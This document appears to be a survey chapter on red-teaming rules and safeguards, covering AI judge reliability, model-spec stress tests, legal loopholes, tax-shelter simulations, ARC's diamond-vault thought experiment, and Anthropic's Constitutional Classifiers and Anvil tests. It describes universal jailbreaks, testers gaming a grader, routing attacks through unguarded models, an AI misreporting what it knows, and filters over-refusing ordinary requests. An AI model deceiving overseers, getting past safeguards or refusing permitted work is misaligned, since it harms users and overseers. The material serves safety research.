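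Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter test from the DARPA final, where a patch had to keep the software working and withstand all the teams' attacks, including those its author had never seen. Such a patch earned 3 to 6 points, compared with 1 or 2 for proving that a flaw existed, because a patch saves the software's developers more work.

### Who stopped the attack?

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the blue team. Shen and colleagues tested a minimal defence that got a perfect score this way, without blocking anything. They therefore also report an *attributed* defence rate, which counts only the rounds in which the defence itself blocked the attack or altered the answer. The minimal defence scored 0.000 on this measure. Another defence, which blocked all six attacks it faced, scored 1.000 on both measures.

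Testing defences with only one protected model can hide a large difference between them. The minimal defence and a three-stage defence, both running on the same small model, let through no attacks when they protected one model. When they protected a more permissive model, the minimal defence let through 70% of attacks and the three-stage defence still let through none. Most of these figures come from single runs of thirty rounds, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

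When awarding points, Shen and colleagues also count the model's undelivered answers to blocked attacks. The red team's score depends on the harm in the model's unfiltered answer, and the blue team's score depends on how much of that harm the defence removed. If the harm is 0.9 before the defence acts and 0.1 afterwards, red scores 0.9 and blue scores 0.8. Blocking a weak attack earns the blue team almost nothing. The researchers warn that scoring an answer nobody received may overstate the attack's danger.

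A yes-or-no verdict was too crude, even with planted account numbers to confirm a leak, because sometimes the attacker missed its stated goal but the model leaked a different secret. The platform counted such rounds inconsistently, and the scores from one thirty-round contest added up to only 27. It now grades these rounds separately, counting the unrequested leak as a fault in the system but not as a success for the attacker.

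### When the referee gets it wrong

A program can check whether an answer contains a planted number, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that models had given under attack. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. One judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another, although the requests came from the same set.

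The comparison probably understates how accurate the judges would be over a whole game. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, were missing. The four judges also date from 2024, and a current model might do better. But the red team earns its points from flagged answers, so mistakes among them inflate the attack success rate.

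A red team that makes enough attempts can get false successes even when the judge is nearly always right. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a red team that makes 10,000 attempts at a goal, as one attack in the study could, is almost certain to get at least one false success. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the reported attack success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. For example, a reported rate of 80% with a precision of 40% becomes 32%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

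Adding more judges has limited benefit, because on some topics the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal before declaring a success. Asking the judge an easier question may also help. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) asks its judge which of two answers is better, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them one at a time.

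Where possible, the best remedy is to carry out the attack and see what happens. In the game by Pahwa and colleagues, the attacker's change to a program must build, pass the program's tests and do its intended job. The referee then attacks the changed program in an isolated copy, and the attacker gets credit for a planted flaw only if that attack works. The researchers checked 600 changes both this way and with an ordinary analysis tool, which reads code without running it. The tool flagged 18.3% of the changes that no attack could exploit and missed 4.6% of those that an attack did exploit. A game that relied on the tool would have given attackers credit for 35 flaws that did not work.

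Running the attack also has limits. Each test confirms only the type of flaw it was written for, so the attackers could find new ways to hide a flaw but could not earn points for a new type. Such tests can't show whether an answer about medicines is harmful. When Pahwa and colleagues applied their method to jailbreaks, they went back to an AI judge, but used different judges for training and the final test so that the defender couldn't do well just by learning the first judge's quirks. The defence cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6% under one new judge and from 37.1% to 5.3% under another.

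### Should one side's gain be the other's loss?

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one side gains the other loses. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies this rule to self-play, where copies of one model act as attacker and defender. A judge rates each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe alternative) to 5 (a complete failure). The attacker's reward rises with the rating, and the defender's falls by the same amount. This prevents the two from settling into play that raises both their scores without testing the defender.

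In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the defender tries to maximise a single score that covers both safety and helpfulness, and the attacker tries to minimise it. A plain refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores zero, and a defender that always refuses gains nothing.

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum rule makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, even though gibberish harms no one. A model trained against such an attacker would learn to avoid gibberish but learn little about resisting dangerous requests.

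One solution is to give the attacker points when the defender complies with a request that was originally harmful or refuses one that was originally harmless. The attacker may rephrase the request but must keep its meaning. Gibberish no longer earns points, and the game becomes *non-zero-sum* because both sides can do badly in the same round. The attacker also has a reason to look for over-blocking, which in many games only the organisers check.

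A strict zero-sum rule also gives human red teams good reason to report as little as possible, because they lose their points for a hazard as soon as the blue team patches it. The blue team will then write worse patches because the reports are vague. Organisers can avoid this by awarding points when the referee accepts a hazard and letting the red team keep them after the patch.

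## Can laws, model specifications and other written rules be tested this way?

Researchers have red-teamed model specifications, laws and tax audits, though most stopped before the patching step. Written rules are harder to test than a filter, which anyone can run to see whether it blocks an input. A written rule has no effect until someone reads it and decides what it requires in a particular case, and two careful readers may disagree. The referee therefore has to settle whether the people in a case followed the rules before asking whether the rules failed.

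### Four kinds of fault

A park has the rule "No vehicle may use a motor in the park", which is meant to protect people on foot. The rule can fail in at least four ways.

Another park rule says that help must reach an injured visitor by the fastest means. An ambulance crew at the gate has to break one rule or the other, so the rules contain a *contradiction*. They also have a *gap*, because no rule mentions horses and a rider can gallop into a picnic. The word "vehicle" is an *ambiguity*. One warden turns away an elderly visitor on a mobility scooter, while another decides that scooters are not vehicles and lets a teenager race one down the main path. Owners of electric motorbikes *obey the letter and defeat the purpose* when they switch off their motors at the top of the hill and coast through the park at 50 km/h.

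These faults need different patches. The park can resolve the contradiction by stating which rule wins, fill the gap with a new rule, and clear up the ambiguity with a definition or a few examples. Coasting is harder to patch. A ban on moving faster than walking pace would stop the motorbikes, but it would also stop children on bicycles, which is over-blocking. The park could instead tell its wardens to enforce the rule's purpose, but enforcement would then depend on what each warden thinks that purpose is. The faults also overlap, because people who want to defeat a rule's purpose often start from an ambiguous word.

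### Disagreement as a sign of a fault

One way to find such faults is to give many readers the same hard case and see where they disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with AI models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They reasoned that models trained on a clear specification should behave alike, so wide disagreement may mark a place where the text gives poor guidance.

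The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had extracted from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that an assistant could not answer without favouring one value over the other. They then added two versions of each request in which the user already leaned strongly towards one side. In one request, the user asks for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift gadgets, with no moral lesson. This process produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, of which the researchers treated about 300,000 as distinct.

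Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model graded each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score for a scenario *x* is

*D*(*x*) = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' grades on the first and second value. If five models get 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.7. If they all get 3 or 4, it is at most about 0.5. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios divided most of the models, and in over 220,000 at least one pair of models differed significantly.

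Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. To find out whether disagreement points to faults in a text, Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that are all supposed to follow the same document, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole document and decided by majority whether each answer complied with it. The table shows how often answers failed, counting those the judges called ambiguous as failures.

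| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of five answers fails | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

The last column matters most because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that keeps them. A single failure may only mean that OpenAI trained one model badly. The researchers found such contradictions in requests for information that has legitimate research uses but could also do harm. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume the user's best intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so they broke the second principle if they answered and the first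 if they refused.

The Model Spec was ambiguous on a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer leaned towards fairness and another towards the market, and both failed the requirement to be objective, although it is hard to say what an objective answer would have been. The Model Spec also had gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some gave useful safety advice and others just refused. All five answers passed because the Model Spec did not distinguish helpful refusals from useless ones.

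This is good evidence that disagreement between models is an easy way to find passages worth reading closely, but weaker evidence that any particular passage is faulty. Even among the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models most, over 90% had at least one answer that passed, and a specification may leave room for different answers on purpose. The method can also miss faults that affect every model in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this refusal a breach of the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view, but the disagreement score didn't flag it because the models agreed.

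A bigger worry is that the three judges acting as referee often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of failed answers rises from 9.7% to 49.4%, so the number of faults found in the document can change by a factor of five depending on how the referee counts votes.

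Disagreement between judges would simply be a flaw in a game that tests a filter, but in a game that tests written rules it can show where the rules are unclear, because the judges have to interpret them too. One user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The judge o3 passed a model's answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it considered leaving out well-established theories inaccurate. The Model Spec did not settle whether an omission can break its accuracy rule, which gave its writers a specific gap to fix. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to differing interpretations rather than mistakes.

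Forcing a model to choose between two values can also create a conflict. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank values in the abstract and then to choose between actions in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "depends" or "equal preference". When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This casts doubt on claims about what a model values, including the finding by Zhang and colleagues that OpenAI's models favour efficiency and Claude models favour ethical responsibility. It casts less doubt on the faults found in the Model Spec, because the models there answered in their own words and could hedge.

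The researchers recommend that developers rewrite clauses and run the scenarios again, but did not do this themselves. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since April 2025, so some of these faults may be gone.

### Staying within the letter of the EU AI Act

A firm that wants to avoid a law has better reasons to study its wording than a language model has to study its specification. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) took the role of such firms and looked for ways around the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. They call this conduct "avoision" because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A strategy counted only if it complied with the letter of the Act, worked against its intent, and was worthwhile for the firm. A referee could use the same test for any case where someone obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

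A firm can save money by finding a way around a requirement of the Act, but only if it can argue that it stayed within the text. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or an extra 17% on development costs. Breaking the Act outright can cost up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

They sort the strategies by how much of the Act a firm escapes. The most ambitious firms try to fall outside its *scope*. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers switched to using radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that the rules did not cover. Other firms accept that the Act applies in general but claim an *exemption*, for example by calling commercial work scientific research. Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

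A firm that can do neither may still be able to move into a *category* with fewer duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and adds duties for such models. A developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below this threshold and performs nearly as well. Firms can also shift duties onto their customers. Microsoft has argued that, under European data protection law, schools rather than Microsoft were responsible for telling students about their data.

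One strategy for escaping the Act's scope is to have a person outside the EU review the AI's output and send only their own decision to Europe. For example, a company outside the EU might use AI to rank job applicants for European employers, which the Act treats as high-risk. Running the system abroad doesn't exempt the company, because the Act also covers foreign providers when their system's output is used in the Union. So an employee abroad reads the ranking and writes a shortlist, and the company sends the employer only the shortlist. The company can then argue that the AI's output never entered the EU, because the employer received only a human decision.

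The applicants are hardly any safer, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI and the employee may well copy the ranking, along with any bias in it. The drafters partly foresaw this kind of circumvention. To prevent it, they wrote in a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) that the Act should cover output "intended to be used in the Union". Yew and colleagues think the employee's involvement still leaves room for argument about whose output it is.

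They suggest that lawmakers state plainly that such arrangements remain within scope. In a full game, the red team would then attack that statement. It might ask about a patient in Madrid who gets a second opinion from a radiologist in Boston, who has glanced at an AI's reading of the scan. If minimal human involvement doesn't take the company out of scope, somebody has to specify how much involvement would take the radiologist out of scope.

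This is still largely hypothetical. The Act was new when Yew and colleagues wrote, no court had interpreted it, and they had to take most of their precedents from other laws. They acknowledge that court rulings may make some of the strategies implausible, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. Their list is best read as a set of claimed hazards that no referee has yet judged.

### Why a loophole is not quite a software bug

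The security expert Bruce Schneier compares loopholes in legal codes with vulnerabilities in computer code. In Yew and colleagues' account of the comparison, tax lawyers and accountants are an industry of "black-hat" hackers who search the tax code for flaws to exploit. The comparison is helpful for planning a game because both kinds of code are long and have many interacting parts, and opponents can profit from cases the drafters overlooked. In both, fixing one flaw can leave a similar one in place. For example, US tax authorities disallowed a tax shelter known as BOSS and changed their audits to detect it, but the new audits missed a variant that became known as Son of BOSS.

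Written rules differ from computer programs in how they are applied. A computer executes a flawed program exactly as written, but a court can consider a law's purpose and refuse to reward people who have merely satisfied its wording. The "economic substance" doctrine in US tax law, for example, requires a transaction to have a real economic effect and a business purpose. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues note in *Detecting tax evasion* (2016) that this doctrine can defeat a scheme whose steps each look compliant on their own.

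When people sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, Google argued that the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers outside the state. The court refused to dismiss the case, pointing out that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state. An attack that works every time against a program may therefore work only sometimes against a law, and a referee has to guess how a judge would rule.

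Laws are not necessarily safer than software just because a sensible court can repair a bad rule as it goes, since officials who can read a rule generously can also read it aggressively. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024) used this point to attack SB 1047, a California bill about the largest AI models. Chilson, a lawyer who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked how the state could misuse the bill, whereas most critics of a safety law ask how companies could dodge it. He played two roles, an ambitious prosecutor and an official who wants to stop AI development.

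The prosecutor's case is set in 2030. A security company sends out a faulty update that disables millions of computers, causes $400 million of damage and shuts down a patient's home dialysis machine. A small contractor had checked the update with a tool built on a large AI model. The bill set a threshold of $500 million for a "critical harm" but also included other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable. The bill also required the model's developer to take "reasonable care", and the prosecutor offers the disaster itself as the best evidence that it didn't. The developer may have completed every step in the bill, but the prosecutor pursues it because it is famous and has money.

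Chilson argues that a court might never get to correct this reading. Most FTC cases of this kind settle, because even defendants who expect to win want to avoid the cost of a trial. That weakens the reassuring answer to Schneier's comparison, since a court's sense of a rule's purpose helps only people who can afford to go to court.

Chilson had opposed SB 1047 from the start and picked the least charitable enforcers available. That is reasonable in a red team, but it is little evidence of how likely such a prosecution was. The exercise also left out the people the bill was meant to protect, so it would not have revealed hazards that arise when a developer is too careless and the state is too timid.

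Chilson also argues that engineers can usually update an AI system quickly, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. The time to run a game is therefore before the vote. Something close to a game happened while SB 1047 was still a bill. Critics attacked early drafts, and the sponsors removed criminal penalties, a new regulatory division and its power to set conditions before a model's release.

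Chilson then attacked the amended text. An earlier draft had required developers to certify a model's safety to the regulator before training, and a hostile official could have claimed that training had to wait until the regulator accepted the certificate. The amended bill only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety protocol. Chilson accepted that this made that claim harder to make, but noted that the official could still open an investigation and perhaps get an injunction in the meantime.

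Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody found out how prosecutors would have read it. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, later introduced another frontier AI safety bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. Wiener discussed the lessons of the fight over SB 1047 with two legal scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Chilson announced a programme for red-teaming other AI bills.

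### Tax schemes against audit rules

Hemberg and colleagues, at MIT and the research organisation MITRE, wrote a program called STEALTH that plays both sides. It keeps populations of 100 tax schemes and 100 audit sheets. A scheme is a sequence of transactions among taxpayers and partnerships. An audit sheet lists suspicious features and gives each a weight, and the weights must add up to 1 because auditors cannot examine everything closely. A simulator that contains a simplified version of US partnership tax law determines the result when a scheme is tested against an audit sheet. The program keeps the schemes and sheets that do best against the other side, combines and alters them at random, and repeats this for 100 generations.

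A scheme that creates a deductible loss *L* and gets an audit score *s* earns

*L* × (1 − *s*),

and the audit sheet earns the same amount with a minus sign. A scheme that shelters $79 with an audit score of 0.25 is worth about $59 to the evader. If the score rises to 1, it is worth nothing.

The researchers tested the program on a known scheme called iBOB. Tax is due on the difference between an asset's sale price and its *basis*, which is roughly what the owner paid for it. In their toy version, a taxpayer named Jones controls a partnership that owns a hotel worth $200. Jones's share is $198 of the price and $119 of the basis, so a sale would produce a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that Jones also controls buys the stake in the partnership with a $198 promissory note, which Jones never intends the trust to pay. A tax election then lets the trust raise its share of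 the basis to $198, so the hotel's sale produces no gain to tax.

In the first experiment, the audit sheets had no entry for iBOB. The schemes often began with cruder tricks, the sheets gave more weight to those tricks, and iBOB then took over because no sheet could detect it. This happened in 34 of the 100 runs. In the second experiment, the researchers added an entry for iBOB, and it never spread. They also tried a version in which every sheet had to ignore one feature, and there the schemes and sheets kept changing in response to each other. When they gave the hotel more layers of ownership, the program found a version of iBOB that worked in the new structure.

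Unlike the attacks on the Model Spec and the AI Act, the program included a blue team that responded to the red team, but that blue team was weak. It could change the weight given to existing grounds for suspicion but could not add new ones. The researchers supplied the patch that stopped iBOB. They had also limited the red team to a short menu of assets, partners and prices that contained all the pieces of the scheme, so finding iBOB was much easier than finding the next Son of BOSS in the real tax code. The tax law stayed fixed throughout, and the game tested only rules about whom to audit. This is useful to a tax authority but would not show a legislature how to redraft the law.

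At the time, Hemberg and colleagues still had to compare the program's schemes with real tax returns and show them to experts. Rosen, Warner and others in the group later adapted the work into a book chapter, *Modeling the Co-evolution of Tax Shelters and Audit Priorities*.

### Constitutions for robots

In work at Google DeepMind, the blue team rewrote the rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that take instructions from AI models and can have a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the robot should and should not do. The researchers generated constitutions automatically from real-world data, including photographs and hospital injury reports, instead of relying on people to imagine every accident.

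A language model then plays both sides, looking for situations that a rule would handle badly and amending the rule to allow for them. It looks for rules that block acceptable actions as well as rules that permit dangerous ones. For instance, a rule against handing people sharp objects would stop a kitchen robot from passing a cook a knife, and an amendment could let it offer the handle.

The researchers tested constitutions on their ASIMOV Benchmark, which has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The best generated constitution led to the desired judgement 84.3% of the time, more often than constitutions written by people or no constitution at all. They report that amending a constitution can bring it closer to human preferences, but the 84.3% figure does not measure how much the amendments contributed. Nearly one judgement in six was still wrong, which is a high error rate for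 robots that can physically harm people. Because one model proposes both the hard cases and the amendments, both sides miss any problems that model fails to recognise.

Readable rules have an advantage here over a filter hidden in a model's weights because a person can look at an amendment and strike it out. The researchers count being easy to read and modify among the merits of such constitutions. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Google DeepMind had released the benchmark's successor, the ASIMOV-Agentic Benchmark, alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models.

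### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, plays a game without a computer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 paper by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes it. A *builder* proposes a plan for training an AI safely. A *breaker* describes a possible world, and a possible result of the training, in which the plan fails. The builder changes the plan, and the breaker tries again. The same researchers usually take both parts.

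Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the locks and alarms, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might have worked out that the diamond is gone, even though people still see it on the screen. The researchers want a way to get the AI to report what it knows.

The builder first proposes asking the AI questions whose answers people can check, and rewarding it for correct answers. The breaker replies that this training might produce an AI that says whatever a person watching the screen would believe. Such an AI would give the same answers as an honest one in every case people can check, so the training would reward both equally. But it would say the diamond is safe when the thief holds up the picture.

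The builder can then have people use AI assistants to check harder cases. The breaker responds with a theft too complicated for even the assisted people to follow. If the builder favours the simpler of two possible AIs, hoping that the honest one is simpler, the breaker describes a world in which predicting a person's beliefs is simpler than translating everything the AI knows into human terms. Each change fixes the previous flaw, but the report goes through a series of such exchanges without reaching a plan that the breaker cannot defeat.

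The breaker has an easier job than other red teams. It only has to show that its world is plausible and that nothing in the plan rules it out, not that the world is likely. ARC chose this standard because a plan that survives it should not depend on lucky guesses about how future AI will work, and because a game on paper takes an afternoon, while an experiment might take months. The drawback is that the breaker may reject a plan that would have worked in practice. There is also no independent referee, so two researchers with different ideas of what is plausible could get different results from the same game.

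ARC opened the game to everyone in early 2022 and offered prizes for new plans, or for ideas that got past the known counterexamples. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none of them solved the problem. ARC's researchers then turned to a more mathematical question that arose from the game, which is how to explain a model's behaviour formally enough to notice when the model gives its usual answer for a new reason.

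## How good are red teams at finding failures?

The breaker in ARC's game nearly always wins because it only has to describe a plausible failure. A red team that attacks a working filter has to make the failure happen, and often it can't. When it can't, it is hard to tell whether the rule set was strong or the red team was weak. The most useful evidence comes from cases where two red teams attacked the same or similar rules and one found what the other had missed. Most of these cases involve the filters around AI models, which developers have paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking.

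### Early experiments

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, for which 324 crowdworkers made almost 39,000 attempts to get language models to say something harmful. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds did not. The same year, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. This was much faster than hiring people, but it could only find the kinds of harm that the classifier recognised. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported that people still did better than automated attacks against good defences. New defences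 had brought the attack success rate close to zero on standard tests, which used automated attacks that were mostly limited to a single message, but expert human red-teamers who could carry on a conversation got past them.

### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's guardrails of the same name, which start from written rules. The developers list what a model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model turns the list into a large set of example conversations, and the developers train two filters on them. One filter reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If a red team finds a gap in the list, the blue team can amend the list and retrain the filters.

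The testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a single leaked answer would be much less useful.

Anthropic's first large test was a two-month bounty programme. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours".

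None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six. But the filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. If a false positive counts as much as a missed attack, a filter with that refusal rate would score only 56 out of 100 even if it stopped every attack.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the demonstration, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak,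 another had found a borderline one, and the other two had not met its criteria.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 people as having already got past the filters on the first question. The number who tried is therefore at least 339 and may be much larger, so four in 339 may overstate the success rate among everyone who tried.

### Why did the public find a way through?

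These results are only weak evidence that a crowd is better than an invited team. The public week produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the filters in the bounty programme had been exactly as weak, and such finds came at random at that rate, the programme's 4,720 hours would still have produced none about 28% of the time. If the true effort was only 3,242 hours, the chance of finding none rises to 42%.

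The public also had an easier target. By February Anthropic had built a version of the filters that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration probably used something close to it. In automated tests, that version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. These tests included attacks designed to get around such filters, but unlike the participants' attacks, they could not be adjusted in response to what the filters did.

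The participants also got much more feedback than a real attacker, who can only check a recipe by following it. In the bounty programme, a tester usually sent in a report, learned which answers had passed and could try once more. In the public week, an automatic grader marked answers along the way, and the winners each needed at least 40 rounds of grading on the sixth question. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weakness.

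Lenient marking does not explain the difference. The bounty programme accepted answers with half as much detail as an unguarded model's. In the public week, participants needed roughly 63% as much, because the pass marks for the eight questions add up to 35 points and an unguarded model earned about 56 on average.

Persistence probably mattered more than the size of the crowd. Participants averaged about 11 hours each, compared with 26 for the active testers in the bounty programme. But the four winners, who achieved all the complete passes, each spent at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Together they did about 5% of the work. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a red team has tested. A hundred people who each give up after ten hours will have put in a thousand hours, but they may never reach a hazard that takes one person 33 hours to find.

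Testers in the bounty programme also put some of their effort into exploiting the grader, a language model. It counted how many expected details an answer contained, so very long answers scored well even when they would have been of little use. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of their system. The nine best reports probably contained less dangerous material than their scores suggest, but the testers might have found more flaws in the filters if the grader had been harder to exploit.

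The researchers later ran a random tenth of the testers' queries against several versions of the model. The attack success rate was only about 16% with no safety training or filters, 14% with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% with both filters added. The 99.5% defence success rate is less impressive given that about 84% of the same attacks also failed against a model with no defences. The researchers think many of those attacks failed because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters.

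Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. The best tester succeeded on six questions out of ten, so they assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that this calculation treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because whatever works on one question tends to work on the next.

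### Counting finds per query

Later filters did better in a similar bounty programme. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as a high-risk find if it answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. It divides these finds by the number of queries the testers sent, to make tests of different sizes easier to compare.

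| Filter | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Reads each answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production version adds a detector that reads the protected model's internal activity and uses very little compute. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red teamers spent 1,736 hours testing it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 of those hours to find.

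These rates are based on very few finds. If the production version had been as weak as the filter with two finds, its testers would still have had a nearly 50% chance of finding at most one hazard. If it had been as weak as the previous generation, that chance would have been about 12%. The filters have probably improved, but the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 is weak evidence of that.

In 569,000 queries against the two-stage filter, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same filter, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So a large, well-paid red team can miss a serious hazard that others can find.

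### Anvil

In November 2026, Anthropic introduced Anvil, an automated red team. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西 (Zhidongxi), reported the results the same day. Anvil runs many copies of Claude that attack the target in parallel, each adjusting its next message to the target's last response. Researchers can also give it starting strategies. Anthropic built it because attackers have weeks or months to work on a model after release, while the developer may have only hours or days to test it beforehand.

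Anvil most clearly outperformed people against biosecurity filters. In an earlier bounty programme, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight questions. They got a severe result on one question and weaker results on three more. Anvil attacked the same eight questions behind three generations of the filters. In 23 of the 24 pairings, it found a more severe jailbreak than people had, and in the other it did equally well. It took 24 to 48 hours of elapsed time to find a jailbreak that gave substantially harmful information, but many copies were running at once, so this isn't directly comparable with the 430 hours of human labour. For the same number of queries, though, Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average.

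The cybersecurity test shows how much the score can depend on the referee's definition of success. Red teams had to get a guarded model to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment. Six tasks and four guarded systems again made 24 pairings. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported a breach in 11. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that nine of the 11 did not meet its strict definition, which requires the guarded model to carry out every step. In those nine, the experts had used a second model with weak safeguards or none to write or run the attack code. Anvil met the definition in all 24 pairings, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

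The experts' score is therefore either 11 or two. Two is the better figure for judging the filters alone, since the second model might have done all the dangerous work. But a criminal could also use two models, and any help from the guarded one would be useful. The referee could record such cases separately, as attacks that a guarded model helped with but did not complete.

Anvil also had tools for probing the filter's scores. Anthropic's previous automated red team lacked these, though it could take back a message and try another. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the previous red team completed 75. An outside attacker usually learns only that the filter blocked a message, not how close the message came to getting through. Some of Anvil's advantage may therefore come from access that a real attacker would not have.

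The filters rarely stopped Anvil, but they did slow it down. Most of the cybersecurity tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. In the worst case for the attacker, the safeguards increased the number of messages 28-fold. This helps because sending more messages costs the attacker more money and gives the developer more chances to notice.

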